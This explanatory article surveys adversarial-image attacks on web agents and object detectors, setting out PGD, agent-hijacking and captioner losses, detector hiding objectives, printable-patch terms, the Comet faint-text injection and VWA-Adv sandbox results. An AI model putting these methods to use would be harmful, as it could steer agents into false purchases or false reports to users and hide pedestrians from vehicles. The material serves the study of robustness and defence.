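# Adversarial images against web agents and object detectors: how the attacks work and what the evidence shows

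## How web agents and object detectors use images, and what an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The changes are often, but not always, too slight for a person to notice. The broader term "adversarial example" also covers altered sound, text and other inputs. Most of the early work concerned classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Later work turned to systems whose output leads to an action. A web agent clicks and types in a browser for a user, usually working from screenshots of web pages. An object detector finds people, vehicles and signs in a camera's view, and a car or security system may act on its output.

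Suppose a shopper asks a web agent to find and buy a carpet. The shop's page lists carpets from different sellers, one of whom has altered their product photo. The photo looks ordinary to the shopper, but it causes the agent to click on that seller's carpet, when with the original photo it would have picked another listing. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, built attacks of this kind for retail, accommodation, tutoring and home-service pages.

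The standard example of an adversarial image for object detectors is a printed sheet about 40 cm square. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how its pattern was computed so that a widely used detector no longer detects a person holding the sheet in front of their body. Human observers can still clearly see both the person and the sheet.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that for every picture tested, a barely visible change could fool the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to tiny changes adding up across a picture's many pixels, and gave a fast method for producing such images. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio,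 2016) showed that many of these images still fooled a classifier when photographed with a phone. Changes of viewpoint tended to break the effect until *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) presented solid objects that fooled a classifier from several angles. Stickers on road signs and the first printed attacks on detectors followed. Most targeted stop signs, which all look alike, and the 2019 sheet extended the idea to people, whose appearance varies.

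### From screenshot to click

A web agent uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and writes text, to choose its actions. The VLM cannot click on anything by itself, so it runs inside ordinary software. Han and colleagues divide the loop between the model and this software into four stages.

1. The software takes a screenshot and compiles a list of candidate elements: the buttons, links and listings that the agent may act on next. Each has its own label, such as a number. Some agents draw the numbers onto the screenshot. Others extract the list from the page's underlying code and pass it along as text.
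2. The VLM receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list, and writes a response in free text. It might recommend a click on element 21 and add that this is the product the user described.
3. A short piece of code searches the response for a command in a fixed format, such as "Click [21]", and throws the rest away, including whatever reasons the model gave.
4. The software looks up which element carries the label 21 on the page as it now stands, and the browser clicks it. A new page loads and the loop starts again.

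The lookup in the last stage makes the attack harder because a listing's number can change. Shops reorder their listings, load items late and shift the layout, so the carpet that was number 21 a minute ago may now be number 17. An altered photo that always makes the model output "Click [21]" will then send the click to somebody else's carpet. To succeed reliably, the photo has to make the model output whichever number the seller's listing has at the time.

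Agents also differ in how a picture reaches the model. Some use a captioner, a separate model that describes images in words, and give its captions to the VLM along with the screenshot. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats the captioner as a separate point of attack, since it often runs on the user's side and its parameters are likely to be public. Computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop, add further steps. In the systems that *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes, a screen parser marks the items the agent can act on with numbered boxes and writes a matching description. The software then usually resizes the screenshot to fit the model, so the attacker's pixel changes have to still work after resizing.

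Commercial tools follow the same loop but produce a different kind of output. In Google's *Computer use* documentation, the developer's program sends a prompt and a screenshot and receives a proposed click, scroll or keystroke. The example response in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation gives a click as a pair of screen coordinates, with no element label. Such a system outputs no label for an adversarial image to manipulate, so a result on a label-based research agent does not automatically apply to it.

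### From camera frame to vehicle

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Its neural network first turns the pixels into features, which are numbers that represent simple patterns such as edges in the early layers and more abstract patterns in the later ones. It then uses these features to compute a large set of candidate boxes. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 pixel cells and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction contains a box's position, width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore has 13 by 13 cells and yields 845 candidate boxes, most of which normally cover background. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions in a first pass, then refine and classify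 them in a second.

The software then drops every candidate box whose confidence falls below a threshold, which Thys and colleagues set at 0.4 when they counted missed people. A hiding attack exploits this step to make a detector miss a real object. To hide a pedestrian, the printed sheet must lower the confidence of every box on the person below the threshold, but it doesn't have to make the detector label the person as something else. If four boxes cover the person at first and the sheet suppresses only three, the detector still finds the person. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the presence of many boxes at different scales as a reason why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

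Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that newer detectors of the DETR family do not need this step. The survey also covers the appearing attack, which is the reverse of hiding an object. The attacker raises the scores of boxes on empty background until the detector reports an object that is not there. Other attacks change only the class of a detected object, or flood the clean-up step with false boxes to slow the system down.

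In a vehicle, the detector's boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame, estimates where each object is heading, and typically keeps tracking an object for a short while after its box disappears. A planner combines the tracks with the map, the car's own speed and, in many cars, radar or lidar data, then decides whether to brake or steer. The car may therefore drive no differently if the detector misses a pedestrian for one frame, but very differently if it misses them for two seconds.

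### Budgets, patches and access

To keep an alteration inconspicuous, researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A digital image normally stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16/255, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. The limit applies to each value separately, so every pixel can change by the full 16 steps at once. Han and colleagues use 16/255. Wu and colleagues use 16/256, which is practically the same, and call it a common standard for imperceptibility. This standard is a numerical convention rather than a test on viewers, and noise of that size is easier to see on a plain sky than on a patterned carpet. In a well-known early demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues needed a budget of only about one step.

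An adversarial patch is an alteration confined to one region, either printed or shown on a screen. Printed patches usually have no limit on how much each pixel can change. Thys and colleagues started from random values and used whatever pattern worked, with a preference for printable colours and smooth transitions. On a screen, the region is one picture among others, and Aichberger and colleagues also limited the pixel changes in their patches so that the picture still looked normal.

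How much the attacker knows about the model matters as much as how much they may change the image. In a white-box attack, they have the target model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they don't have the parameters and can at most submit inputs and look at the results. NIST adds a gray-box range in between, where an attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as mainly a test against the worst case. An attack on a single agent can be white-box for one part and black-box for another if the captioner is public and the VLM behind it is not. A white-box attack also doesn't require breaking into the victim's system. In the attacks that Han and colleagues model, the attacker studies an open copy of the agent beforehand and cannot inspect or modify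 the one the shopper is running.

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that the perturbation transfers. A perturbation transfers if it also works on a model or task it was not computed for. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. If 80 of 100 images fool the surrogate and 40 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, although the attacker has succeeded with only 40 of the 100 images.

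That last figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. To interpret an agent's ASR, readers need to know whether the researchers scored the model's output, the executed action or the final state, such as a completed order. In the carpet example, "Click [21]" may count as a success if they score the output but a failure if they score the action, because number 21 is now a different carpet.

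The common score for detectors is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. AP summarizes this trade-off in one number, and higher is better. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by a set amount. Many papers report mAP, the mean of AP over all classes, but Nguyen and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an average over several overlap thresholds, so two mAP figures may not be comparable. A successful hiding attack lowers AP, but recall or ASR more directly measures how often it hides a given pedestrian.

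### Who the attacker is

On the web, the attacker is an ordinary user of the site. Wu and colleagues assume a seller or the owner of a post, who can edit their own listing or post but can't change the page's design, other people's products, the agent or the user's request. In their image setting, the attacker controls one picture that takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels. Han and colleagues also allow the attacker one image, a product thumbnail or profile photo, which must be fixed in advance without knowing where on the page it will appear or what will surround it. Aichberger and colleagues add social media posts, advertisements, PDF files and desktop wallpapers as places to put an adversarial image. Some studies assume much more control, up to every pixel on the page, so their success rates apply to a more powerful attacker.

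Such an attacker may want to make a sale, but the goals Wu and colleagues set also include making the agent post a comment or misreport an item's price or colour.

An attacker targeting a detector places a printed pattern in a scene, for example by carrying a sheet past a surveillance camera or putting a sticker on a road sign. They control little beyond the print. Distance, angle, lighting, blur and camera noise all change how the pattern appears in the pixels the detector receives. A seller's photo on a shopping site stays digital throughout and is altered mainly by resizing and compression. A purely digital test is therefore weaker evidence of a practical attack on a detector than on a web agent. Someone who can edit individual pixels in a car's camera feed already has access to the car's systems, whereas a seller needs only an account to edit the pixels of their own product photo.

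### Altered pixels and text in a picture

News reports, and some technical ones, confuse the optimised pixel changes described so far with typographic attacks, which use words. *Dyslexify* (2025) defines a typographic attack as inserting written text into an image to change a model's behaviour. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studies the version in which the text is an instruction, with browser agents among the systems at risk. The text can also appear on physical objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests printed stickers on a household robot and cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which text in the image cut accuracy by 26% on average. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) raises the same concern about self-driving cars and drones.

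Written instructions and optimised perturbations differ in how they work, not in how visible they are. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, and Perplexity's Comet browser treated them as commands when a user took a screenshot of the page. Hardly anyone would notice that text, whereas the perturbation on the sheet that hides a pedestrian from a detector is obvious. A person can read the faint text by turning up the contrast, and the attack can work on any model that reads well enough, without access to its parameters. An optimised perturbation contains no text at any contrast. Its effect depends on the parameters of the model it was computed on, and it may have no effect on another. A filter that extracts and checks the words in an image might catch the written instructions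 but cannot detect the perturbation.

Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, which reports on the work of Aichberger's group, quotes a researcher who describes many pixels adjusted very slightly. The article also refers to invisible "messages" and "malicious code" in the pixels, but the image contains no code. United Nations University points out that this differs from steganography, which hides a message or file that a recipient later extracts with the right tool. An adversarial image has no hidden message to extract, and the command first appears when the model processes the image and writes its response.

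An attack on the captioner starts as a pixel perturbation and then works like an injected instruction. Wu and colleagues optimise an image's pixels so that the captioner writes a sentence of the attacker's choosing, which the VLM then receives as ordinary text. A defence that checks text can therefore examine that sentence.

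## What the attacker optimises, on a screen and on a printed surface

An attacker computes the carpet seller's photo and the pedestrian's printed sheet in much the same way. They define a number, called the loss, that is low when the model does what they want. They work out how each pixel affects the loss and adjust the pixels to lower it. The two attacks differ in what the loss includes and in what happens to the pixels before they reach the model.

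### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument on a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A product photo of 150 by 150 pixels, with three colours per pixel, has 67,500 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.001. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 16/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only about 0.00006 on average, but together they raise it by 67,500 × 0.001 × 16/255, or about 4.2.

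If the model converts an option's score into a probability with the usual logistic function, adding 4.2 to the score raises the probability from 2% to about 58%.

In general, the score moves by the budget times the average weight times the number of values. The budget limits each value separately, so it stays the same for larger pictures. A 300 by 300 pixel photo with the same average weight would allow a shift of about 17.

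Random noise of the same strength has very little effect, because about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. In the example, random signs would typically move the score by about 0.016, some 260 times less than the chosen signs. A model can therefore work well on grainy photos and still fail on an adversarial one. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random noise added, but it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

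The attacker uses the gradient because real networks are not linear and so have no fixed weight for each pixel. The gradient is a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, takes the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value once, by the full budget, in that direction. For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible perturbation within the budget. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, but with a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range, which is clearly visible.

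### Where the linear picture fails

Many image networks are made of linear pieces with different slopes. If the linear account held, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece, or at least in pieces with similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked this by computing every point where the network changes slope on the straight line between the two images. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. Along the line, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

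The 250% figure comes from small classifiers of digits and thumbnail-sized photos, so it is not an estimate for a large vision-language model. The study is still evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. The sum of small changes explains how a faint perturbation can have a large effect, but it does not predict how large the effect on a given network will be.

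Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also attribute the sensitivity to many small contributions, but ones that arise inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that interfere with one target feature, and their effects on it add up.

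Gorton and Lewis studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. In toy networks that packed 100 features into 20 units, they found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability to attack, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to cause the vulnerability but not necessary for it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds a mechanism, in which a network trained against attacks drops the features that small perturbations can easily disrupt, and so has fewer to pack in. It still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

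### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can do without the answer, since the gradient is all they need. But because the gradient changes along the way, one large step is often a poor choice. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. For an attacker who wants a particular output, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

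Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the rules. In words:

1. Compute how each pixel value affects the loss for the current image.
2. Move every value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Put back any value that has broken a limit. With a budget of 16, a value that started at 100 and has reached 117 goes back to 116.
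4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong adds the gradient step instead of subtracting it, which raises the loss on the correct answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use this form of projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. A photo therefore has many adversarial versions, and learning to recognise one does not protect a defender against the rest. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD, but could not rule out rare perturbations that do.

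They also found that as the budget grew, successful perturbations became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. This fits what Sotoudeh and Thakur later measured.

### Three objectives for attacks on agents

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, so the main choice in an attack on a web agent is the loss. Researchers have used three objectives.

The most direct raises the likelihood of chosen output. A VLM writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the attacker wants a response of M tokens, y₁ to y_M, the loss is

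L = −(1/M) · Σⱼ log P( yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, screenshot, request )

The loss is close to zero when the model gives every wanted token a probability close to 1, given the tokens before it.

Long targets are much harder to produce than short ones. If each token has a 90% chance of being correct, the model produces a five-token command correctly 59% of the time, but a 50-token response only 0.5% of the time. Agents discard most of the response, so Han and colleagues traced each agent's code to find which parts reach the browser, and counted only those tokens in the loss. This cut the number of target tokens by 87.4% on average. Aichberger and colleagues could not shorten their target as much, because it was a series of complete operating system commands, each in the exact format that the agent's software accepts.

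Where the agent uses a captioner, the attacker can apply the same formula to that model instead. Wu and colleagues write it as

maximise log π( z | x + δ ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

where π is the captioner, x the seller's original picture, δ the perturbation, ε the budget and z the sentence that the attacker wants as the caption. The captioner receives the picture without the page around it, which makes this an easier problem than steering the VLM through a full screenshot. The loss stops at the caption, however. Whether the VLM then acts on the false sentence is outside the calculation.

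The third objective is for agents whose parts are all closed. It uses CLIP, a family of open models that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The attacker moves the picture's embedding towards a chosen text z and away from an unwanted text z⁻, often an accurate description:

maximise Σᵢ [ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(z) ) − cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(z⁻) ) ]

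Eᵢ stands for the encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. A seller of a black bag might choose "a white bag" for z and "a black bag" for z⁻. Wu and colleagues summed over several CLIP models because a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to transfer to a model they cannot inspect, though the attacker loses precision. The objective changes what the picture appears to show, but does not specify a click or any other words the agent should write.

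### Detector objectives

The output of a detector is a set of boxes with scores, so the attacker builds the loss from those. For a hiding attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

L = max over all cells s and boxes b of P( stop sign | s, b )

Their version of YOLOv2 had 1,805 boxes, five for each cell in a 19 by 19 grid. Minimising the highest box score lowers the scores of all the boxes in turn, because once the strongest box scores below the next one, the loss depends on the next one instead.

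Thys and colleagues compared three scores an attacker might lower to hide a person: the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two. They digitally pasted the patch optimised for each score onto test photos and measured recall, counting the people detected in the clean photos as 100%.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 78% |
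| Computed to lower the product | 39% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26% |

Lowering the class score tends to make the detector label the person as something else, so it still draws a box around them. One of the patches computed with the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector's score for "teddy bear" was higher than its score for "person". Such a patch is also less likely to transfer to a detector that has no teddy-bear class.

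Attackers can also target the detector's hidden layers. To hide a sign, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, minimise the sum of the box confidence, the class probability and a third term that shrinks as the altered sign's hidden-layer features move away from those of a clean sign. They credit the third term with a 7% gain in the distances and angles at which the attack worked.

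A patch does not have to touch the object. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, found that a patch made for classifiers had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which they attributed to the roughly 20,000 regions this detector considers in each image. They then trained a patch using the detector's own training loss, which covers both the positions and the classes of boxes, with the patch as the only "correct" object in the image. A 20-by-20-pixel square in the corner cut mean average precision from 75.1% to about 1%. This was a digital test with full control over the pixels, so it is weak evidence of how a sticker would perform in a real street.

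In an appearing attack, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the attacker raises objectness scores instead of lowering them. The attack succeeds if even one box scores above the threshold. Distance makes this difficult, because the same print covers many pixels from nearby and only a few from far away. Zhao and colleagues computed one pattern for long range and another for short range, then nested the two in a single print.

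### Averaging over transformations

None of these losses accounts for how a pattern changes when it is printed and photographed. In 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that printed signs that fooled a classifier on cropped photos did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The paper argued that a successful pattern would have to survive changes in scale, viewing angle and illumination, and small shifts in where the detector places its box.

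Athalye and colleagues had a way to build such changes into the optimisation, which they called Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a range T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and minimises the average loss over that range:

minimise the average, over t drawn from T, of L( t(x′) )

Here x′ is the altered image and t(x′) is that image after one random transformation. At every step, the software draws a new batch of transformations, applies them to the current pattern and averages the gradients. It keeps a pixel change only if the change helps the attack in most of the simulated views. Each transformation must be differentiable so that the software can calculate the gradient with respect to the pattern.

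An attack that has to work under a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues' perturbations for flat images had to withstand shifts, rotations and changes in lighting. For solid objects seen from many sides, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger than for flat images, measured in a colour space that approximates human perception.

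The attacker chooses the transformations in T to match the conditions where they expect the attack to happen. For a hand-held sheet, Thys and colleagues varied rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise. Eykholt and colleagues also varied a sign's position in the frame, because a sign that moves across the picture falls into different grid cells, and the attack then has to suppress detections from different boxes. Zhao and colleagues also varied the background, using scenes where the object would normally appear. They noted that earlier attacks on detectors had worked at 12 metres at most, while a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake.

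Simulated views can mislead if the geometry is wrong. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and compared the results with photographs. A simpler method that only rotates and warps a flat patch in the image predicted high success from close, slanting views, but the physical patch almost never worked from those views. A patch that worked in the view it was computed for often failed outside a narrow range of positions. Averaging over simulated views with realistic geometry widened that range.

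### Printability and smoothness

Printers cannot produce every colour that a screen can, and they often reproduce a colour inaccurately. Thys and colleagues therefore added a printability term, which takes each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a set of printable ones and adds up the distances:

L_nps = Σ over pixels p of min over printable colours c of | p − c |

A pixel with a printable colour adds nothing.

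They also added a smoothness term, called total variation, which compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right:

L_tv = Σᵢⱼ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

If a pixel differs from these neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4, it adds 0.5. Fine speckle therefore costs a lot and broad patches of colour cost little, which is useful because a camera blurs speckle away at a distance. The full loss is

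L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

where L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. In this formula α and β are weights that the researchers set by trial.

Both terms may matter less than their frequent use in work on printed patches suggests. Yuan and Zhang found that the terms mainly affected how printable or smooth a patch was, while realistic averaging did more to widen the range of views in which the patch worked.

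### What varies on a web page

A picture on a web page has no viewing angle. Han and colleagues argue that the variation that matters there is in where the listing appears, which rival listings surround it and what label it has. A photo optimised on one saved screenshot may depend on all three.

They solve this with the same averaging, over pages instead of camera views. At each step the software puts the altered photo into a random slot among the listings, fills the other slots with random pictures of similar products, and rebuilds the list of candidate elements. It also updates the target output, so if the carpet is element 21 on one simulated page and element 17 on the next, the target changes from "Click [21]" to "Click [17]". The optimisation can then succeed only by tying the output to the altered photo, whatever its number. The rest of the page stays fixed, so the method does not prepare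 for a complete redesign of the site.

Standard image software shrinks screenshots in a way that blocks the gradient, so Han and colleagues and Aichberger and colleagues both replaced that operation with a differentiable version. The screen parser that Aichberger and colleagues faced also has no usable gradient, so they picked a region that none of the parser's numbered boxes crossed and required the perturbation to leave the parser's output unchanged. After every optimisation step, they rounded the pixel values to whole numbers because a screenshot cannot store fractions.

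In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues found that the CLIP objective worked much better when the altered picture filled more of the screenshot, and worse when other text on the page described the original picture.

| | Altered picture on a screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Change per pixel | Tiny, often at most 16 steps out of 255 | As vivid as the printer allows |
| Area | One picture on the page | One sheet, poster or sticker |
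| Path to the model | Screenshot and resizing; arrives almost intact | Printer, lighting, lens and sensor; arrives altered |
| What varies | Position, neighbouring items, element labels, size | Distance, angle, light, background |
| Extra limits | Whole-number pixel values, no interference with the screen parser | Printable colours, smooth transitions |

### From a low loss to a success rate

When one of these optimisations succeeds, it proves that a perturbation within the stated limits can make a known model produce the wrong output under the simulated conditions. This refutes any claim that the model is safe within those limits. A failed optimisation does not prove that the model is safe, because a different loss or a better search might still find such a perturbation.

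Neither result shows how often an attack would work in practice. The loss averages over pages or camera views that the researchers chose, and nobody knows how closely those match the pages that shoppers open or the streets that cars drive down. It also covers only the model's output, before the agent's software looks up a label or a car's tracker fills in a missing frame. To find out how often a shopper would end up with the wrong carpet, researchers have to run the whole agent on pages not used in the optimisation and count the purchases.

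## Sandbox experiments that trace one altered image through a web agent

Counting wrong purchases on a live shop would mean deceiving real customers, so researchers run agents in a sandbox, a private copy of a website that they can reset after every run. In a sandbox, unlike on a live site, researchers can also give one part of an agent the altered picture and another part the original to find out which part passes the error on. Wu and colleagues did this for several types of agent, using a set of tasks they call VWA-Adv.

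Experiments like this give good evidence of what causes a wrong click but don't reliably show how often one would happen in real use. The researchers choose the tasks, the image and the page where the agent starts, and a live shop has pop-ups, logins and changing search results that the sandbox copy may lack. Most of these choices favour the attacker. But Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as only a lower bound on the risk, because they adapted existing methods and someone may find a better one.

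### How the 200 tasks work

VWA-Adv contains 200 tasks on three simulated sites: a shop, a classifieds site and a forum modelled on Reddit. They build on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks that require looking at pictures, such as finding the most recent blue motorcycle priced between $1,000 and $2,000. The researchers turned VisualWebArena tasks into attacks in four steps.

1. They copied the user's request, or reworded it to suit the attack.
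2. They picked one image at random from those that the best agent of the time had seen while doing the errand.
3. They picked one of 26 templates for the attacker's goal and filled it in, making sure that this goal and the user's had different success criteria.
4. They started the agent on the page with that image instead of the home page, so that it was sure to encounter the image.

Sixteen of the templates are for "illusioning", in which the agent treats something false about the page as true, such as a wrong colour, price or number of reviews. The other ten are for "goal misdirection", in which the agent does something the user never asked for, such as upvoting a post. The attacker could change only the chosen image, by at most 16/256 per pixel value. That image took up less than 5% of the screenshot, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

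The best web agent of 2024, GPT-4V with a captioner, completed only 17% of VisualWebArena tasks, and an agent that fails at most tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that this agent had completed before, so the attack rates apply to tasks that a 2024 agent could handle. When the agent repeated these tasks with clean images, it succeeded 82% of the time, because GPT-4V's answers varied from one run to the next.

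After the agent stopped, the software scored the attack by checking the final state: what was in the cart, which page was open, what text the agent had submitted in a form, or what it had replied to the user. A false caption counted as a success only if it led to one of these outcomes. An attack that misstated a price could succeed through a wrong reply alone, but an attack meant to sell a product had to get that product into the cart.

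### The agent as a graph

Wu and colleagues trace an attack by drawing the agent as a graph. Each component, such as the captioner or the VLM that chooses the actions, is a node. An edge runs from each component to any component that receives its output. The edge's weight is the share of runs in which that output serves the attacker.

In their example, the captioner writes the attacker's caption in 80% of runs, so the edge from the captioner to the VLM has a weight of 0.8. The VLM acts on such a caption half the time, so the edge from the VLM to the final outcome has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the ASR is 40%.

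An agent whose captioner failed in only 40% of runs, but whose VLM acted on every false caption, would have the same attack success rate. The edge weights distinguish the two agents. Slightly improving the second agent's captioner would help little, because its VLM never rejects a false caption.

The multiplication works only when the attack has a single path to the outcome. In most real agents, the altered image also reaches the VLM directly, as part of the screenshot, and some agents send their results back for another attempt. In those cases the researchers have to measure each edge by running the agent.

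### Attacks through an open captioner

Wu and colleagues used LLaVA, a small open model, as the captioner. They had full access to the captioner's parameters when attacking it, but not to the VLM's. The attack achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the VLM and in 31% with GPT-4o.

The first version of their paper, from 2024, reports the two kinds of goal separately. With GPT-4V, illusioning succeeded in 75% of tasks and goal misdirection in 57%. Illusioning succeeded in 56% of tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58% with Claude 3 Opus. These illusioning rates were only slightly lower than the rates at which the models carried out the user's request on clean pages, which were 82% for GPT-4V, 62% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 61% for Claude 3 Opus.

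The graph helps explain why GPT-4o resisted the attack better than GPT-4V. The attack got the adversarial text into 92% of the captions. If every success came through a caption, GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions it received (0.31 / 0.92). The captioner works the same way with either VLM, so GPT-4V must have acted on roughly 73% of the false captions it received. The improvement was therefore in the VLM, and the captioner remained almost completely open to attack. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize instructions from its user and developer over outside text.

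The researchers also tried placing the attacker's text in the page's text, which worked on GPT-4o in 40% of tasks. An attacker who could only alter one image succeeded about three quarters as often as one who could add text to the page. Every task required looking at the screenshot, so GPT-4o could have compared the caption with the picture, which still looked normal.

The captions that the attack tried to force ranged from short image descriptions to whole paragraphs of instructions. One description, "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass", would be enough to mislead an agent looking for a blue motorcycle. The paragraphs, partly in capitals, contained instructions to upvote a post or to tell the user that a product was sold out. The captioner reproduced word for word 11 of the 12 target texts printed in the paper.

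Removing the captioner would block this route but make the agent less accurate. GPT-4V took the right step on ordinary tasks 89% of the time with captions and 65% without them. The captions helped most on pages with many small pictures, which include most shopping pages.

### Attacks with no open component

If every component is closed, the attacker can fall back on the CLIP objective, which steers the image's embedding towards a chosen description. Wu and colleagues tested this attack on two versions of the GPT-4o agent. In one, GPT-4o wrote its own caption for each image separately. The attack made 38% of these captions adversarial and achieved its goal in 19% of tasks. In the other version, which had no captions, it achieved its goal in 10% of tasks. The first version of the paper reported task success rates for GPT-4V of 43% with self-written captions and 21% without captions.

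The perturbation transferred quite well to a closed model given only the picture. In a separate test, GPT-4V's description of the altered picture matched the attacker's text 71% of the time. Without the term that pushes the picture away from the unwanted description, the figure was 46%. With one CLIP model instead of four, it was 9% to 31%, depending on which model was used. Optimising the picture at a lower resolution also helped. The researchers think this is because a larger picture gives the optimiser more freedom to exploit quirks of the CLIP models that other models do not share.

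This attack is black-box but requires some model access. While optimising the picture, the researchers had VLMs describe intermediate versions and kept the one whose description came closest to the target. An attacker who could not query any similar model would probably do worse.

Most of the loss occurs when the picture becomes a small part of a full page. To study this, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank background, with the first one altered, and asked the model to pick the first picture that matched the attacker's description. They varied the size of the pictures and the screenshot, and added text from the original listings in half the conditions.

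| Picture and screenshot size (pixels) | Picture's share of the width | Attack success without listing text | Attack success with listing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 1/16 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 1/8 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 1/4 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 1/2 | 55% | 38% |

Adding text alongside the picture lowered the attack's success rate at every size. A listing title such as "1973 Suzuki TS250" gives the model some information about the product whatever the photo appears to show. Without text, the success rate rose steadily as the picture filled more of the screen, but with text, 256-pixel pictures did better than 128-pixel ones even where they filled a smaller share. The picture's pixel count may therefore matter too.

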